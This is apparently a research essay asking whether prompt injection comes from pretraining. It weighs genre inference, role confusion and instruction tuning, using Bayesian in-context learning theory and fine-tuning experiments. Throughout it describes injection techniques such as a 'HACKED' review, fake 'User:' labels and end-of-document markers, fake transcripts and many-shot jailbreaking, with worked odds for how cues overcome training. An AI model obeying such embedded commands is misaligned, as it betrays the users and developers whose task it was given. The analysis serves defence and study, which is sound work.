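# Is prompt injection a product of pretraining? Genre inference and instruction following in language models

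## The hypothesis and its rivals

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a language model to process text from outside. The attacker hides a command in that text, and the model carries out the command instead of the task its user or developer set. *Jatmo* (Piet, Alrashed and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a shop that uses a model to summarise customer reviews. One review contains a fake summary followed by an order to print only the word "HACKED", and the model prints it. An email or a manual can also contain a command that no attacker planted, so the neutral term for any command in text the model should only read is "embedded instruction".

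One explanation attributes language models' vulnerability to prompt injection to their pretraining. On this view, a model infers what kind of document it is continuing and follows an instruction if that is what usually comes next in such documents.

### From predicting text to taking requests

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text, most of it from the web. A base model is one that has only been pretrained.

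Nothing in that procedure marks requests as things to fulfil. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, use the line "Give me a recipe for tiramisu". A base model may well continue it with "Give me a recipe for cake". This is a sensible prediction, because a request with no answer after it looks like the start of a list of requests, where the next item would be another request.

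This happens with real models. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that GPT-3 learned to predict the next word of internet text, not to do what a user wants. When OpenAI prompted it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced four similar requests, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, described GPT-3 as "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage".

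If the tiramisu line appears on a question-and-answer page, with the asker's name above it and the word "Answer" below, the likely continuation is a recipe, because an answer usually follows on pages like that. The surrounding text changes the continuation even though the model's parameters stay the same. Early users relied on this. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) recall in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that a model prompted with "What is 1+1?" might respond with "What is 2+2?", so people typed "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it to make a response the natural continuation.

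Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. It includes instruction tuning, which is further training on pairs of instructions and good responses, and reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. InstructGPT, a post-trained version of GPT-3, answered the moon-landing request. Today's chat models are post-trained models that take prompts in which special tokens called role tags replace the typed labels. The application inserts these tags to mark which parts of the prompt come from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself.

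Role tags also indicate authority. OpenAI, for instance, assigns each instruction an authority level, so that a model has a rule for choosing when the company, a developer and a user want different things. A web page that a tool has fetched has the lowest level. The model should use the page as information but not follow instructions in it. Prompt injection occurs when the model follows them anyway.

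### Genre, role and persona

Genre here means the kind of document a text belongs to, together with what usually follows in it. It differs from topic. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of web text by topic and separately by format, meaning a page's "style, intent and venue". Their 24 formats are close to genres. Recipes, for example, fall under tutorials, while question-and-answer forums are a separate format. Topic and format were almost independent of each other (about 0.10 on a scale where 0 means no overlap). The word "tiramisu" can therefore appear in a tutorial, a comment thread or a short story, and the text that follows it will differ in each.

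A model can use genre only if it can be inferred from the text, and mostly it can. Working from the text alone, a classifier with 140 million parameters assigned the same format as a model almost three thousand times its size on about 89% of the pages where the larger model was confident. So the information is available to a predictor, but this doesn't show whether a chat model's obedience depends on it.

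Genre is similar to two other notions, role and persona. Role is who wrote a given part of the prompt, and persona is who is answering. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses "persona" for the characters a model learns to simulate in pretraining, and describes post-training as refining one of them, the Assistant.

Suppose a user asks a chat model to summarise a page from a cookery forum, and the page contains the line "Give me a recipe for tiramisu". The model outputs a recipe. Three different errors could produce what looks like the same recipe. The model may have mistaken the genre, continuing the page as a forum thread in which a recipe would come next. It may have mistaken the role, treating the line as the user's own request. Or its persona may have slipped, so that it replied as a keen forum member instead of the Assistant.

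### Claims A, B and C

The hypothesis that prompt injection is a product of pretraining bundles together three claims, which need separate evidence.

A. Models learn the ability to follow instructions in pretraining.

B. Whether a model obeys an embedded instruction depends on the genre it infers.

C. Post-training therefore cannot remove prompt injection, only make it rarer.

Claim A has the most initial support. The web is full of questions followed by answers and exercises followed by solutions, so a good predictor of web text has to learn which response belongs to which request. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that its post-training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, reasoning that the procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, a model tuned only on school mathematics still mostly responded to a request for tiramisu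 with a normal-looking recipe, which it can hardly have learned from the mathematics. However, as Hewitt and colleagues point out, developers increasingly mix instruction data into pretraining. For such a model, claim A is true almost by definition and no longer tells us what ordinary web text teaches. To guard against this, they repeated their experiments on OLMo, whose makers had not deliberately included instruction data, and reached similar conclusions.

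The best predictor of a text weights each possible source by how well it explains the text so far, a general idea that *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) states for artificial languages. Claim B is that chat models still work roughly like this after post-training, and that a stranger's text in the middle of a prompt can shift the weights. The version worth testing is that genre is the main difference between injections that work and those that fail. The weaker version, that genre has some influence on obedience, is hard to deny and not very interesting.

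Claim C does not follow from A and B, because the origin of a behaviour does not settle whether later training can remove it. GPT-3's tendency to respond to a request with more requests came from pretraining, yet InstructGPT answered the same prompt properly. C also needs a premise, roughly that whatever post-training a developer applies, an attacker can still write some text that shifts the inferred genre towards one where obedience is likely. That may well be true, but it is a claim about the limits of training, and the origin of the behaviour is not evidence for it.

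A defender of C could reply that InstructGPT only made the old behaviour rarer, since some odd prompt might bring it back. That is a fair reply, but it depends on a very strict meaning of "remove". If one lapse in a million prompts means that training has failed to remove a behaviour, then training probably never removes any behaviour, and those learned in pretraining are not a special case.

A small amount of training can change behaviour a great deal, as InstructGPT showed. The 2% figure, which describes one procedure from 2022, therefore doesn't supply the missing premise that post-training is too slight to rewrite what pretraining built. Marks and colleagues think post-training mostly reuses what pretraining put there, but they note that some of a finished model's internal representations are new. These could in principle include a dependable record of where each piece of text came from.

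C could also be true if A and B were false. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) traces the root cause to natural language, which serves as data, instruction and policy at once. If that is right, no model that receives all its input as text can be fully safe, however it learned to follow instructions. This explains why injection is possible better than it explains why one attempt works and another fails, and it is compatible with every explanation below.

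### Three other explanations

The most common alternative blames instruction tuning. Piet and colleagues argue that developers train models to follow instructions in their input, and that the models then also follow instructions in the part meant as data. Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, likewise describe training models to follow instructions "present anywhere in their input". This is plausible because tuning examples traditionally reward compliance and seldom contain a command that the model should ignore. Piet and colleagues make the stronger claim that a model cannot follow instructions at all before instruction tuning. That contradicts claim A, and the mathematics-tuned model's tiramisu recipe is strong evidence against it. The recipe is consistent with a weaker version, in which pretraining gives the model the ability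 to follow instructions and instruction tuning makes it ready to follow any command in its input. Someone who holds the weaker version can accept A and still reject B, and would expect better tuning data to fix most of the problem.

Ye and colleagues think the model mistakes who is speaking. In their account, a command on a web page works because it sounds like something a user would write, and the model relies on how the text sounds rather than how it is tagged. They support this with role probes, classifiers that use a model's internal activity to identify who it thinks wrote a passage. Their account overlaps with claim B despite the different labels, since the speaker is part of what defines a genre, and a typed "User:" is a cue to both. The two accounts differ on text that changes the kind of document without changing the apparent author.

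Another possibility is that models recognize the injection and comply anyway. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, had five models act as customer service agents and sent them a mixture of attacks and harmless questions. At every layer, a simple classifier applied to the models' internal states could tell the attacks from the harmless questions at least 80% of the time. Yet replacing the internal state of a model that obeyed an attack with the average state from runs that had resisted made little difference until late in the network. In their main test model, which has 36 layers, the effect was negligible up to layer 18 and peaked at layer 24.

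So the signs of an attack are present long before the point where an intervention can change the outcome. This doesn't show that the model recognises an attack as an attack. At the first layer, the classifier may be detecting little more than typical attack vocabulary, and Wen and colleagues describe the early layers as mainly handling surface text. Most of their attacks came in the user's turn. When they put the commands inside retrieved documents, the case that matters most for claim B, overwriting with the resistant state worked no better than overwriting with a random state of the same size.

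### What each account predicts

Comparing base models, chat models and narrowly tuned models helps to tell these explanations apart. A narrowly tuned model is a base model that developers have tuned on a single task, such as summarising reviews, with no instructions in its training inputs. The role and recognition accounts come from work on chat models, so their entries for the other two kinds are extrapolations.

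| Account | Base model | Narrowly tuned model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred genre (claim B) | Obeys where the surrounding document makes a response likely; otherwise just continues the text | Seldom obeys, except when the injected text makes the input look like another kind of document | Obeys more or less often as the framing changes, even with the same command, tag and apparent speaker |
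| Instruction tuning (strong form) | Does not obey under any framing | Practically never obeys | Obeys commands anywhere in the input, until tuning includes commands to ignore |
| Misjudged speaker | Goes by typed labels and style, having learned no tags | Seldom obeys, having learned no role that gives orders | Obeys more often the more the text sounds like the user |
| Recognition without resistance | No clear prediction, since it has no rule to break | No clear prediction | Shows internal signs of the attack even in runs where it obeys |

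The base model provides the cleanest test of the strong instruction-tuning account, because a single framing that reliably produces obedience would refute it. The narrowly tuned model is a less decisive test than it looks. Nearly everyone expects it to obey rarely, so the success rate alone is weak evidence, and the common features of the exceptions are more informative. Suri and McCrae found some exceptions in models of this type and attributed them to the tutorials and programming forums in the pretraining text. That explanation is close to claim A and quite different from the one their paper opens with.

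In chat models, it is hard to tell whether an attack works because of the genre the model infers or because the model mistakes who is speaking. Many attacks change both. For example, a fake transcript pasted into a web page makes the page look like a chat and the command look like the user's. A fetched page containing a worksheet, with a solution under every exercise but the last, would separate the two explanations because a worksheet doesn't look like a message from the user. If the user asked for a summary and the model solved the last exercise, genre would explain that, but confusion about the speaker would not.

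A model may obey a planted command because it mistakes the command for the user's, or it may correctly identify the source and obey anyway. The resulting text is the same in both cases, so outputs alone cannot show which happened. Ye and colleagues make this point about earlier behavioural studies, and it is why they measure what happens inside the model.

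## Theory: in-context learning as inference about the document

Claim B presupposes that a language model infers what kind of document its prompt is and continues it accordingly. The best-developed theory of this comes from research on in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. Given the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to learn from examples, and ordinary text rarely lists unrelated people and their nationalities in this way.

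Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that the model infers what kind of document the examples in its prompt would come from and continues accordingly. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), in their survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, credit them with the first Bayesian account. The survey also covers rival explanations, such as the idea that the network runs something like regression or gradient descent on the examples.

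### Documents with a hidden concept

Xie and colleagues start from an artificial procedure for making documents. The procedure first draws a latent concept, θ, at random from a prior distribution p(θ). A hidden Markov model then generates the text by moving at random between hidden states and emitting a token from each. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state, and the concept sets these probabilities. In a short biography, for instance, a state that emits names tends to lead to one that emits nationalities, and then to one that emits occupations. Another concept could use the same states and words but move between the states in a different order.

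A predictor sees only the tokens. To predict them well it has to infer the concept, because the same word leads to different continuations under different concepts. Xie and colleagues assume that pretraining has succeeded completely, so that the network's predictions match the true probabilities of this procedure. Its prediction for any prompt is then an average over concepts:

p(output | prompt) = Σ over θ of p(output | θ, prompt) × p(θ | prompt)

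(The sum becomes an integral if concepts vary continuously.) The weight p(θ | prompt) is called the posterior. By Bayes' rule it is proportional to p(prompt | θ) × p(θ), so a concept gets a large weight if it was common to begin with and makes the prompt likely. The formula describes what perfect predictions would look like, whether or not the network carries out this calculation explicitly.

### When examples pick out the right concept

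A list of examples contains jumps that are improbable under any concept, even the right one. After "German", a biography would continue with an occupation, but the prompt jumps to "Mahatma Gandhi". These jumps add noise to the comparison between concepts.

Let θ* be the concept behind the examples and n the number of examples. Compared with θ*, the prompt gives a rival concept θ a likelihood of exp(n × r), where

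r = (1/n) × log [ p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*) ]

If r settles at a negative value, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. A rival that loses a factor of 3 with each example is 243 times less plausible after five. Xie and colleagues show that r does settle at a negative value if

Σ over j of KL_j(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL_j measures how much better θ* predicts the j-th token of an example than θ does, on average and in log units. The two ε terms bound the misleading evidence from the abrupt start of each example and from the separators between examples. If the inequality holds for every rival θ, Xie and colleagues call θ* distinguishable. They prove that the network's top prediction then converges to the best possible answer as the number of examples grows.

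Longer examples help because they increase the left side of the inequality but not the right. Both the questions and the answers in the prompt provide evidence. Any rivals too similar to θ* to rule out also make similar predictions. When such rivals exist, under further assumptions, the extra error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the examples.

The proof assumes that the separator between examples is not much likelier under one concept than under another. Xie and colleagues remark that "an adversarial delimiter could look like part of the input" and make the assumption to exclude such cases. An attacker who plants a fake end-of-document marker in a web page violates it by deliberately choosing a separator that favours one reading. The averaging formula still applies to that page, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the right concept dominates the average.

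### Results on GINC

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated a small artificial dataset called GINC (Generative IN-Context learning dataset). It has 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens in all, drawn from five concepts. They trained transformers (the architecture of today's language models) and LSTMs (an older design) on it, then tested both on prompts with up to 64 examples.

Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. With 64 examples of ten tokens each and a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a 4-layer transformer reached about 60%, a 16-layer transformer 85% and an LSTM 96%. The LSTM may have had an unfair advantage, since its design resembles a hidden Markov model.

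The experiments that removed parts of the set-up are more informative. When Xie and colleagues trained a transformer on documents from a single concept, extra examples did not help it. Training on random transitions also failed, even though that data contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. So the network learned from examples only if its training documents had a consistent hidden property that differed from one document to the next.

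In-context learning also failed when the prompts came from five concepts that were absent from pretraining. In this small setting, a prompt could only select a concept the network had already learned. This fits claim A, because if the same is true of base models in general, a prompt can bring out instruction following only if the model learned it in pretraining. But GINC contains no instructions, and five concepts are very few compared with what a web-scale model learns.

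### The same arithmetic for injected commands

To apply the theory to prompt injection, replace the concept with a genre g and the output with obedience to an embedded instruction:

p(obey | context) = Σ over g of p(obey | context, g) × p(g | context)

This formula holds for any system and any way of sorting documents into genres, so it is not a hypothesis by itself. It becomes one if we also assume that p(obey | context, g) stays roughly constant within a genre. Rewording a page would then change obedience mainly by changing the genre the model infers. Claim B would be false if a model obeyed some wordings far more than others while inferring the same genre, although the formula would still hold.

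Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are only two genres, "command addressed to the model", in which the model obeys with probability 0.9, and "quoted material", in which it obeys with probability 0.02. An ordinary command on a web page starts with odds of 1 to 19 of being in the command genre, or a probability of 5%. The model then obeys it with probability 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.064, or about 6%.

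Now an attacker adds cues, such as a fake "User:" label, that are 20 times more likely in the command genre than in quoted material. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the command genre by 20, which makes them 20 to 19, and obedience rises to about 47%. The developer responds with training that cuts the prior odds to 1 to 999, which lowers obedience to about 4% when the attacker uses the same cues. But if the attacker finds cues that are 1,000 times more likely in the command genre, the odds become almost even again and obedience rises to about 46%.

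| Situation (invented numbers) | Prior odds of "command" | Cues favour "command" by | Resulting odds | Chance of obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command on a page | 1 to 19 | 1 | 1 to 19 | 6% |
| Attack | 1 to 19 | 20 | 20 to 19 | 47% |
| Same attack after training | 1 to 999 | 20 | 20 to 999 | 4% |
| Stronger attack after training | 1 to 999 | 1,000 | 1,000 to 999 | 46% |

Lowering a prior therefore helps only against limited evidence. In the example, training means the attacker needs cues about 53 times stronger. Whether that is enough protection depends on how strong the cues in a text can get. The strengths of independent cues multiply, so three cues of strength 10 would give the attacker the required 1,000. Real cues overlap, so their combined strength is lower. Claim C requires that attackers can always find enough cues, which the formula does not show.

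A signal of where the text came from could keep an attacker's cues from raising obedience, provided that attackers cannot imitate the signal. Suppose every token from a web page carries a mark that genuine commands never carry. The mark multiplies the odds of the command genre by zero, so no other cue can raise them. Obedience then stays at the 2% rate for quoted material, whatever the attacker writes.

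A source signal that is strong but not perfect enters the sum in the same way as a lower prior, and a strong enough cue could still outweigh it. But the signal applies only to text from outside. Lowering the prior for all text also makes the model less likely to obey its real user, which limits how far a developer can lower it. A source signal does not have this side effect, so developers can make it as strong as training allows.

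Role tags are supposed to be a signal of this kind, but Ye and colleagues' results on role confusion suggest that current models often rely on style instead. Developers could also try to teach models the signal earlier, by labelling documents with their source during pretraining.

Even a perfect source signal would not lower the remaining 2%, because that is how often the model obeys after inferring the genre correctly. If models recognise injections and comply anyway, this is the rate that is too high. Post-training could in principle reduce it directly, without changing how the model infers genre.

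### Examples as evidence, steering as a change of prior

Taking logarithms turns multiplied odds into sums, which gives a prediction that researchers can test on real models. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, compared two ways of changing a model's behaviour. One is to put examples of the behaviour in the prompt. The other is activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it runs. The vector is the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts.

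They propose that examples act as evidence and that steering shifts the prior. For a target concept c, such as a particular persona, their model is

log odds of c = b + a × m + γ × N^(1−α)

Here b is the log prior odds, m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples, and a, γ and α are constants fitted to the data. The exponent makes each example count for less than the one before. Exact Bayesian updating on independent examples would have α = 0. Bigelow and colleagues introduced the discount because earlier work had found that predictions improve with context more slowly than under exact updating.

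Most of their tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. They asked it whether it would say statements that fit a persona, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one, after showing it up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant had answered in character. As the number of exchanges grew, the chance of an in-character answer stayed low at first, then rose steeply and levelled off. The steep rise came after fewer exchanges when the model was steered towards the persona, and after more when it was steered away. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the fitted formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. The formula also predicted the point at which the persona would become more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97.

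This offers an explanation of many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills the prompt with examples of a model misbehaving until it joins in. Without steering, the crossover comes at

N* = (−b / γ)^(1/(1−α))

examples. If α were 0.5, training that doubled the size of the negative log prior odds would quadruple the number of examples that the attacker needs. The crossover would move further away but would still exist, as in the invented example.

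The high correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula has four free constants for each persona and many other accounts would also produce an S-shaped curve. Bigelow and colleagues chose behaviours that they expected the model to adopt within 128 examples, so the data could not reveal whether some behaviours never appear, however long the context. They fitted average behaviour rather than responses to individual prompts, and considered only two hypotheses at a time. The results were similar on two other chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and on a sentiment task with swapped labels, which makes it less likely that the pattern is peculiar to one model or to personas.

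The set-up also differs from prompt injection in who appears to be speaking. The examples were in real user and assistant turns, so the model read what looked like its own past behaviour. Someone who controls only a web page cannot write those turns. The results show that context can outweigh a suppressed prior in a post-trained model, but they don't measure how much weight the model gives to a quoted page.

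Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained small transformers on mixtures of artificial tasks. In one task, the network estimated the mix of balls in an urn from a series of draws. The networks mostly behaved like one of two Bayesian predictors: a memorising predictor, which assigns probability only to the urns that appeared in training, or a generalising predictor, which assigns it to every urn that could have appeared. More varied training tasks made the networks behave more like the generalising predictor, but with an intermediate number of tasks, longer training shifted them back towards memorising. So even where a Bayesian description fits closely, the prior depends on how diverse the data was and how long training lasted. We therefore could not infer a chat model's genre priors from the share of each genre on the web alone.

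### Do language models update like Bayesians?

A more direct test looks for a property that every Bayesian predictor must have. If the order of the observations carries no information (statisticians call such data exchangeable), the predictor's forecasts must satisfy the martingale property. *Martingale Score* (2025) states it as a rule about beliefs: averaged over what might be observed next, the posterior must equal the prior. A predictor that expects to become more confident of something should already be more confident of it. For a sequence of observations Z, the property reads

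p(Z_{n+1} = z | Z_1, …, Z_n) = p(Z_{n+k} = z | Z_1, …, Z_n) for every k

Suppose a model has seen 50 tosses of a bent coin and gives heads a probability of 0.6 on the next toss. If it generates more tosses and also uses those to predict, its average forecast for toss 100 should still be 0.6, because the generated tosses contain no new information about the coin.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran this kind of test on Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models. Given 50 observations resembling coin flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor when generating 25 more, although GPT-4 often did not. Violations became more frequent when the models generated 100. On data from a bell curve, all the models except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on short texts about symptoms and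 diseases. The researchers concluded that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

Their finding rules out one version of the theory, in which a language model is an exact Bayesian predictor for exchangeable data. It is much weaker evidence against the version that claim B needs. Order matters in a hidden Markov model, so even a perfect predictor of Xie and colleagues' documents could be sensitive to the order of the examples in a prompt. The accuracy of their own GINC transformer varied by 10 to 40 percentage points between orderings of the same four examples. Web text is not exchangeable either. People who make up "random" coin tosses tend to alternate too much, and a Bayesian predictor that had learned this from the web would not treat a list of zeros and ones as the record of a fair experiment.

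GPT-3 followed the Bayesian pattern on the coin data better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did, and Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may be the reason. If post-training changes how a model weighs evidence, results from base models may not apply to the chat models that claim B is about.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, replied to Falck and colleagues by running the test on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had a model answer the same question many times, with its earlier answers in context, and read the exact probability of each option from the model's output. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilised. Putting five independently sampled answers in the prompt reduced the drift, as did fine-tuning the model to match its early predictions to its later ones.

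The reply makes the violations look temporary, at least in this setting, but it doesn't establish that the models are Bayesian. Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. That property can also hold without much inference. A model could satisfy it by repeating a randomly chosen earlier answer, regardless of the question. If 60% of its answers so far were B, the next would be B with probability 0.6, and the expected share of B would stay at 60%.

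Some of the early drift may also come from the model adjusting to the unusual prompt format. On a benchmark of common-sense questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 78% when asked directly and 50% when asked to produce a series of answers. With five sampled answers in the prompt, it scored 78% again. If the format did contribute, the drift resembles what the genre hypothesis would predict, though Kim and colleagues did not test that explanation.

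Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) respond differently in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They accept that reordering examples changes a model's predictions, which exact Bayesian prediction on exchangeable data forbids, and measure how much worse the model predicts than an ideal Bayesian would. After 256 observations of a two-valued variable, the gap was 0.020 bits per prediction for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and 0.011 bits for one with 14 billion. These gaps are small compared with the one bit of uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ideal than to a simple rule that uses observed frequencies, especially when the model had seen few observations.

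That is a good defence of the Bayesian description for everyday prediction. It is less useful for security, because average loss over randomly generated sequences is weak evidence of how the model will respond to prompts chosen by an attacker. An attacker can try many wordings and keep the one that makes the model depart furthest from sensible inference.

The dispute undermines the precision of the theory's predictions but not their direction. Claim B requires that stronger cues for a genre make the behaviour typical of that genre more likely, but it doesn't require perfect coherence. Nobody should expect to measure a prior and a few cues in a real chat model and calculate an exact probability, like the 47% in the invented example.

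### Inferring structure or copying tokens

A model might also adapt to its prompt without inferring anything about the document. The main candidate mechanism is an induction circuit, a group of attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that copies earlier patterns. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a circuit in which one head records at each token which token came before it. When the model reads "A", a second head looks for earlier places where "A" appeared and finds the token that followed, such as "B". The circuit then makes the model more likely to predict "B" next.

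Researchers have used random walks to try to separate copying from inference. They arrange unrelated words on a hidden map, such as a four-by-four grid, and write a text by stepping from each word to a random neighbour. The model reads the text and has to predict a valid next word. Park and colleagues (2025) found that, with enough context, the model's internal representations of the words come to reflect the map's layout, which looks like inference.

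In a 2026 blog post, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Arditi objected that copying is enough to do the task. Consecutive words in a walk are always neighbours, so repeating an earlier step always produces a valid one. Arditi's experiments support this, since disabling the attention heads in the induction circuit substantially reduced performance.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave the base version of Llama-3.1-8B texts that alternated between walks on a grid and walks on a ring, sometimes with the same 16 words on both. When the two kinds of walk were evenly mixed, they found maps of both the grid and the ring in the model's activations, in separate directions. They argue that if the model were only accumulating local transitions, it should have produced a single blurred map.

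They also tested whether these activations affect the output. They took two prompts that ended on the same word, one from a grid walk and one from a ring walk, and inserted the activation from the last position of the grid run into the ring run. In late layers, this almost completely transferred the preference for grid neighbours. It also raised the probability of neighbours that had never followed that word in the ring prompt. The model seems not to have copied these neighbours from the ring prompt, but it could have copied them from the grid prompt before the activation was moved, since that prompt was a long walk in which those pairs could well have occurred.

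A steering test avoids part of this problem because it adds one general "grid minus ring" direction computed from other texts. This direction recovered about 45% of the difference between the two prompts, while random directions had almost no effect. But steering worked much less well for specific pairs missing from the prompt. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that inference and copying operate side by side. Their results are hard to explain by copying alone, but they do not show how much each process contributes.

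The two are also less distinct than the debate suggests. In *In-Context Algebra* (2025), transformers learned to solve algebra problems in which every sequence assigned new meanings to the symbols. They still developed copying mechanisms, but what they copied depended on relations they had worked out from the sequence. In other tasks, the answer isn't in the prompt at all. A model that continues "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo" must take the answer from what it learned in training.

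For prompt injection, the distinction matters most when a page contains a fake transcript. If the transcript shows five commands, each followed by compliance, a copying mechanism could continue the pattern without any inference about the kind of document. A single command in an otherwise ordinary page has no earlier compliance to copy. The model may well copy the word "HACKED" from the command "print HACKED", but copying does not explain why it treats the command as something to carry out. A single command is therefore a better test of claim B than a fake transcript.

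A model may infer a structure without using it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), models reliably continued a random walk when the experimenters wrote it into the start of the model's own response, but often failed to produce a valid next word when the same kind of walk appeared in the user's message. Embedded instructions also arrive outside the model's own response, so the result suggests that a model could correctly represent a web page as, say, a worksheet and still not behave as if it were writing one. Evidence that a model represents genre is therefore not enough to show that genre controls obedience.

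### From latent concept to genre

No study in this line of work varied the kind of document around a command and measured whether the model obeyed it, so none tested genre in the sense claim B requires. The latent concept is a table of transition probabilities in GINC, mostly a persona in the steering experiments, and a map in the random walks. Like genre, each is a hidden property that shapes a text, which makes it plausible that the findings extend to genre.

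The closest study is *Stories in Space* by Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026). They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short stories one sentence at a time and asked it to rate, from 0 to 10, how well various emotions and story genres applied so far. Simple linear classifiers, reading the model's activations on the story alone, predicted the genre ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Steering the activations changed the ratings. So a chat model keeps track of something like genre as it reads, before anyone asks about it. But the study covered genres of fiction, such as adventure, and measured ratings, so it doesn't show that genre affects whose instructions a model follows.

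Nested documents further complicate the theory, because Xie and colleagues give every document a single concept from beginning to end. When a chat prompt contains a web page with a forum thread, the model must infer both that the document is a conversation with an assistant and that part of it is a quoted thread. The theory could be extended by letting the concept change partway through or by treating "conversation that quotes a forum" as its own genre. Injections would then often result from an error about where the quotation ends, which is close to what Ye and colleagues call role confusion.

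The choice of genres also makes it easy to fit the theory to any result. If an injection succeeds, one can always say that the model inferred a genre in which commands are obeyed. To avoid this circular reasoning, an experiment such as the worksheet test has to measure the inferred genre separately, for example with classifiers trained on other documents, and before checking whether the model obeyed. Claim B predicts that obedience will follow the measured genre and rise steeply in the middle, as Bigelow and colleagues found for personas.

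## Fine-tuning experiments: how little training produces instruction following

If claim A is right and models learn to follow instructions in pretraining, even training that never demonstrates instruction following should bring out the ability. Hewitt and colleagues tested this in 2024 by removing parts of instruction tuning one after another. Other researchers have since repeated the main experiment on newer models, and in 2026 two teams tuned models pretrained on almost nothing written after 1930.

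### Training on answers alone

Instruction tuning raises p(y | x), the probability of a good response y given the instruction x. Response tuning leaves the instruction blank and raises only p(y), the probability of the response, so the model is trained on helpful answers without the requests they belong to. Hewitt ran the experiment only as a check and expected "a nonsense model", according to a summary of the work by Hewitt and colleagues.

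The training data was LIMA, a set of 1,030 carefully chosen instructions and responses. Hewitt and colleagues used two 7-billion-parameter base models, Meta's Llama 2 and the OLMo model mentioned earlier. They scored the results with AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which another language model judges which of two replies to an instruction is better. They always compared against the same base model after ordinary instruction tuning on LIMA, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

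Untuned Llama-2-7B won 2.4% of these comparisons, and the response-tuned version won 43.3%. For OLMo, the figures were 4.7% and 43.7%. The models always output the most probable token, so the good answers were not due to lucky sampling.

Two features of the set-up could have helped the response-tuned models follow instructions. First, the prompts used role tags containing the words "user" and "assistant", which might have indicated how to respond. With the meaningless labels "A" and "B" instead, response-tuned Llama still had a win rate of 41.8%. Second, some answers restate the question, so the model could have learned the link between instructions and responses from them. After GPT-4 found and rewrote 99 such answers, response-tuned OLMo still had a win rate of 43.3%.

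Response tuning does not supply the link between a request and its answer, so that link must come mostly from pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues looked for it directly in base models. For each instruction, they compared the probability of the matching response with that of a good response to some other instruction. Llama-2-7B gave the matching response the higher probability 80.4% of the time before instruction tuning and 77.4% after. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%.

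A base model can rank answers correctly and still almost never output one, because it assigns far more probability to other kinds of text. Suppose that after "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" it assigns invented weights of 900 to further requests, 1 to a tiramisu recipe and 0.01 to an essay on the names of US states. Response tuning makes answers in general more likely. If it multiplies the weights of the recipe and the essay by 10,000, the three weights become 900, 10,000 and 100. The model now outputs the recipe about 91% of the time, even though response tuning never connected the recipe to the request.

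Under the genre hypothesis, the factor of 10,000 is a change in the model's prior over kinds of document. Fine-tuning made text in which an answer comes next more probable, and pretraining had already determined which answer fits. Marks and colleagues would describe a similar change as selecting the Assistant persona. But we can also describe the change without mentioning genre, by saying that answers became more likely, so the experiment supports claim A much more than claim B.

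The ranking test is weaker evidence than response tuning. A text about tiramisu shares many words with a request about tiramisu, so a model could pass by matching topics, without recognizing the request as a request. The test also compares the probabilities of whole responses, which fall with length, so a wrong answer can rank above the right one because it is shorter. That may be partly why the scores are well below 100%.

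### Narrow tasks and hand-written rules

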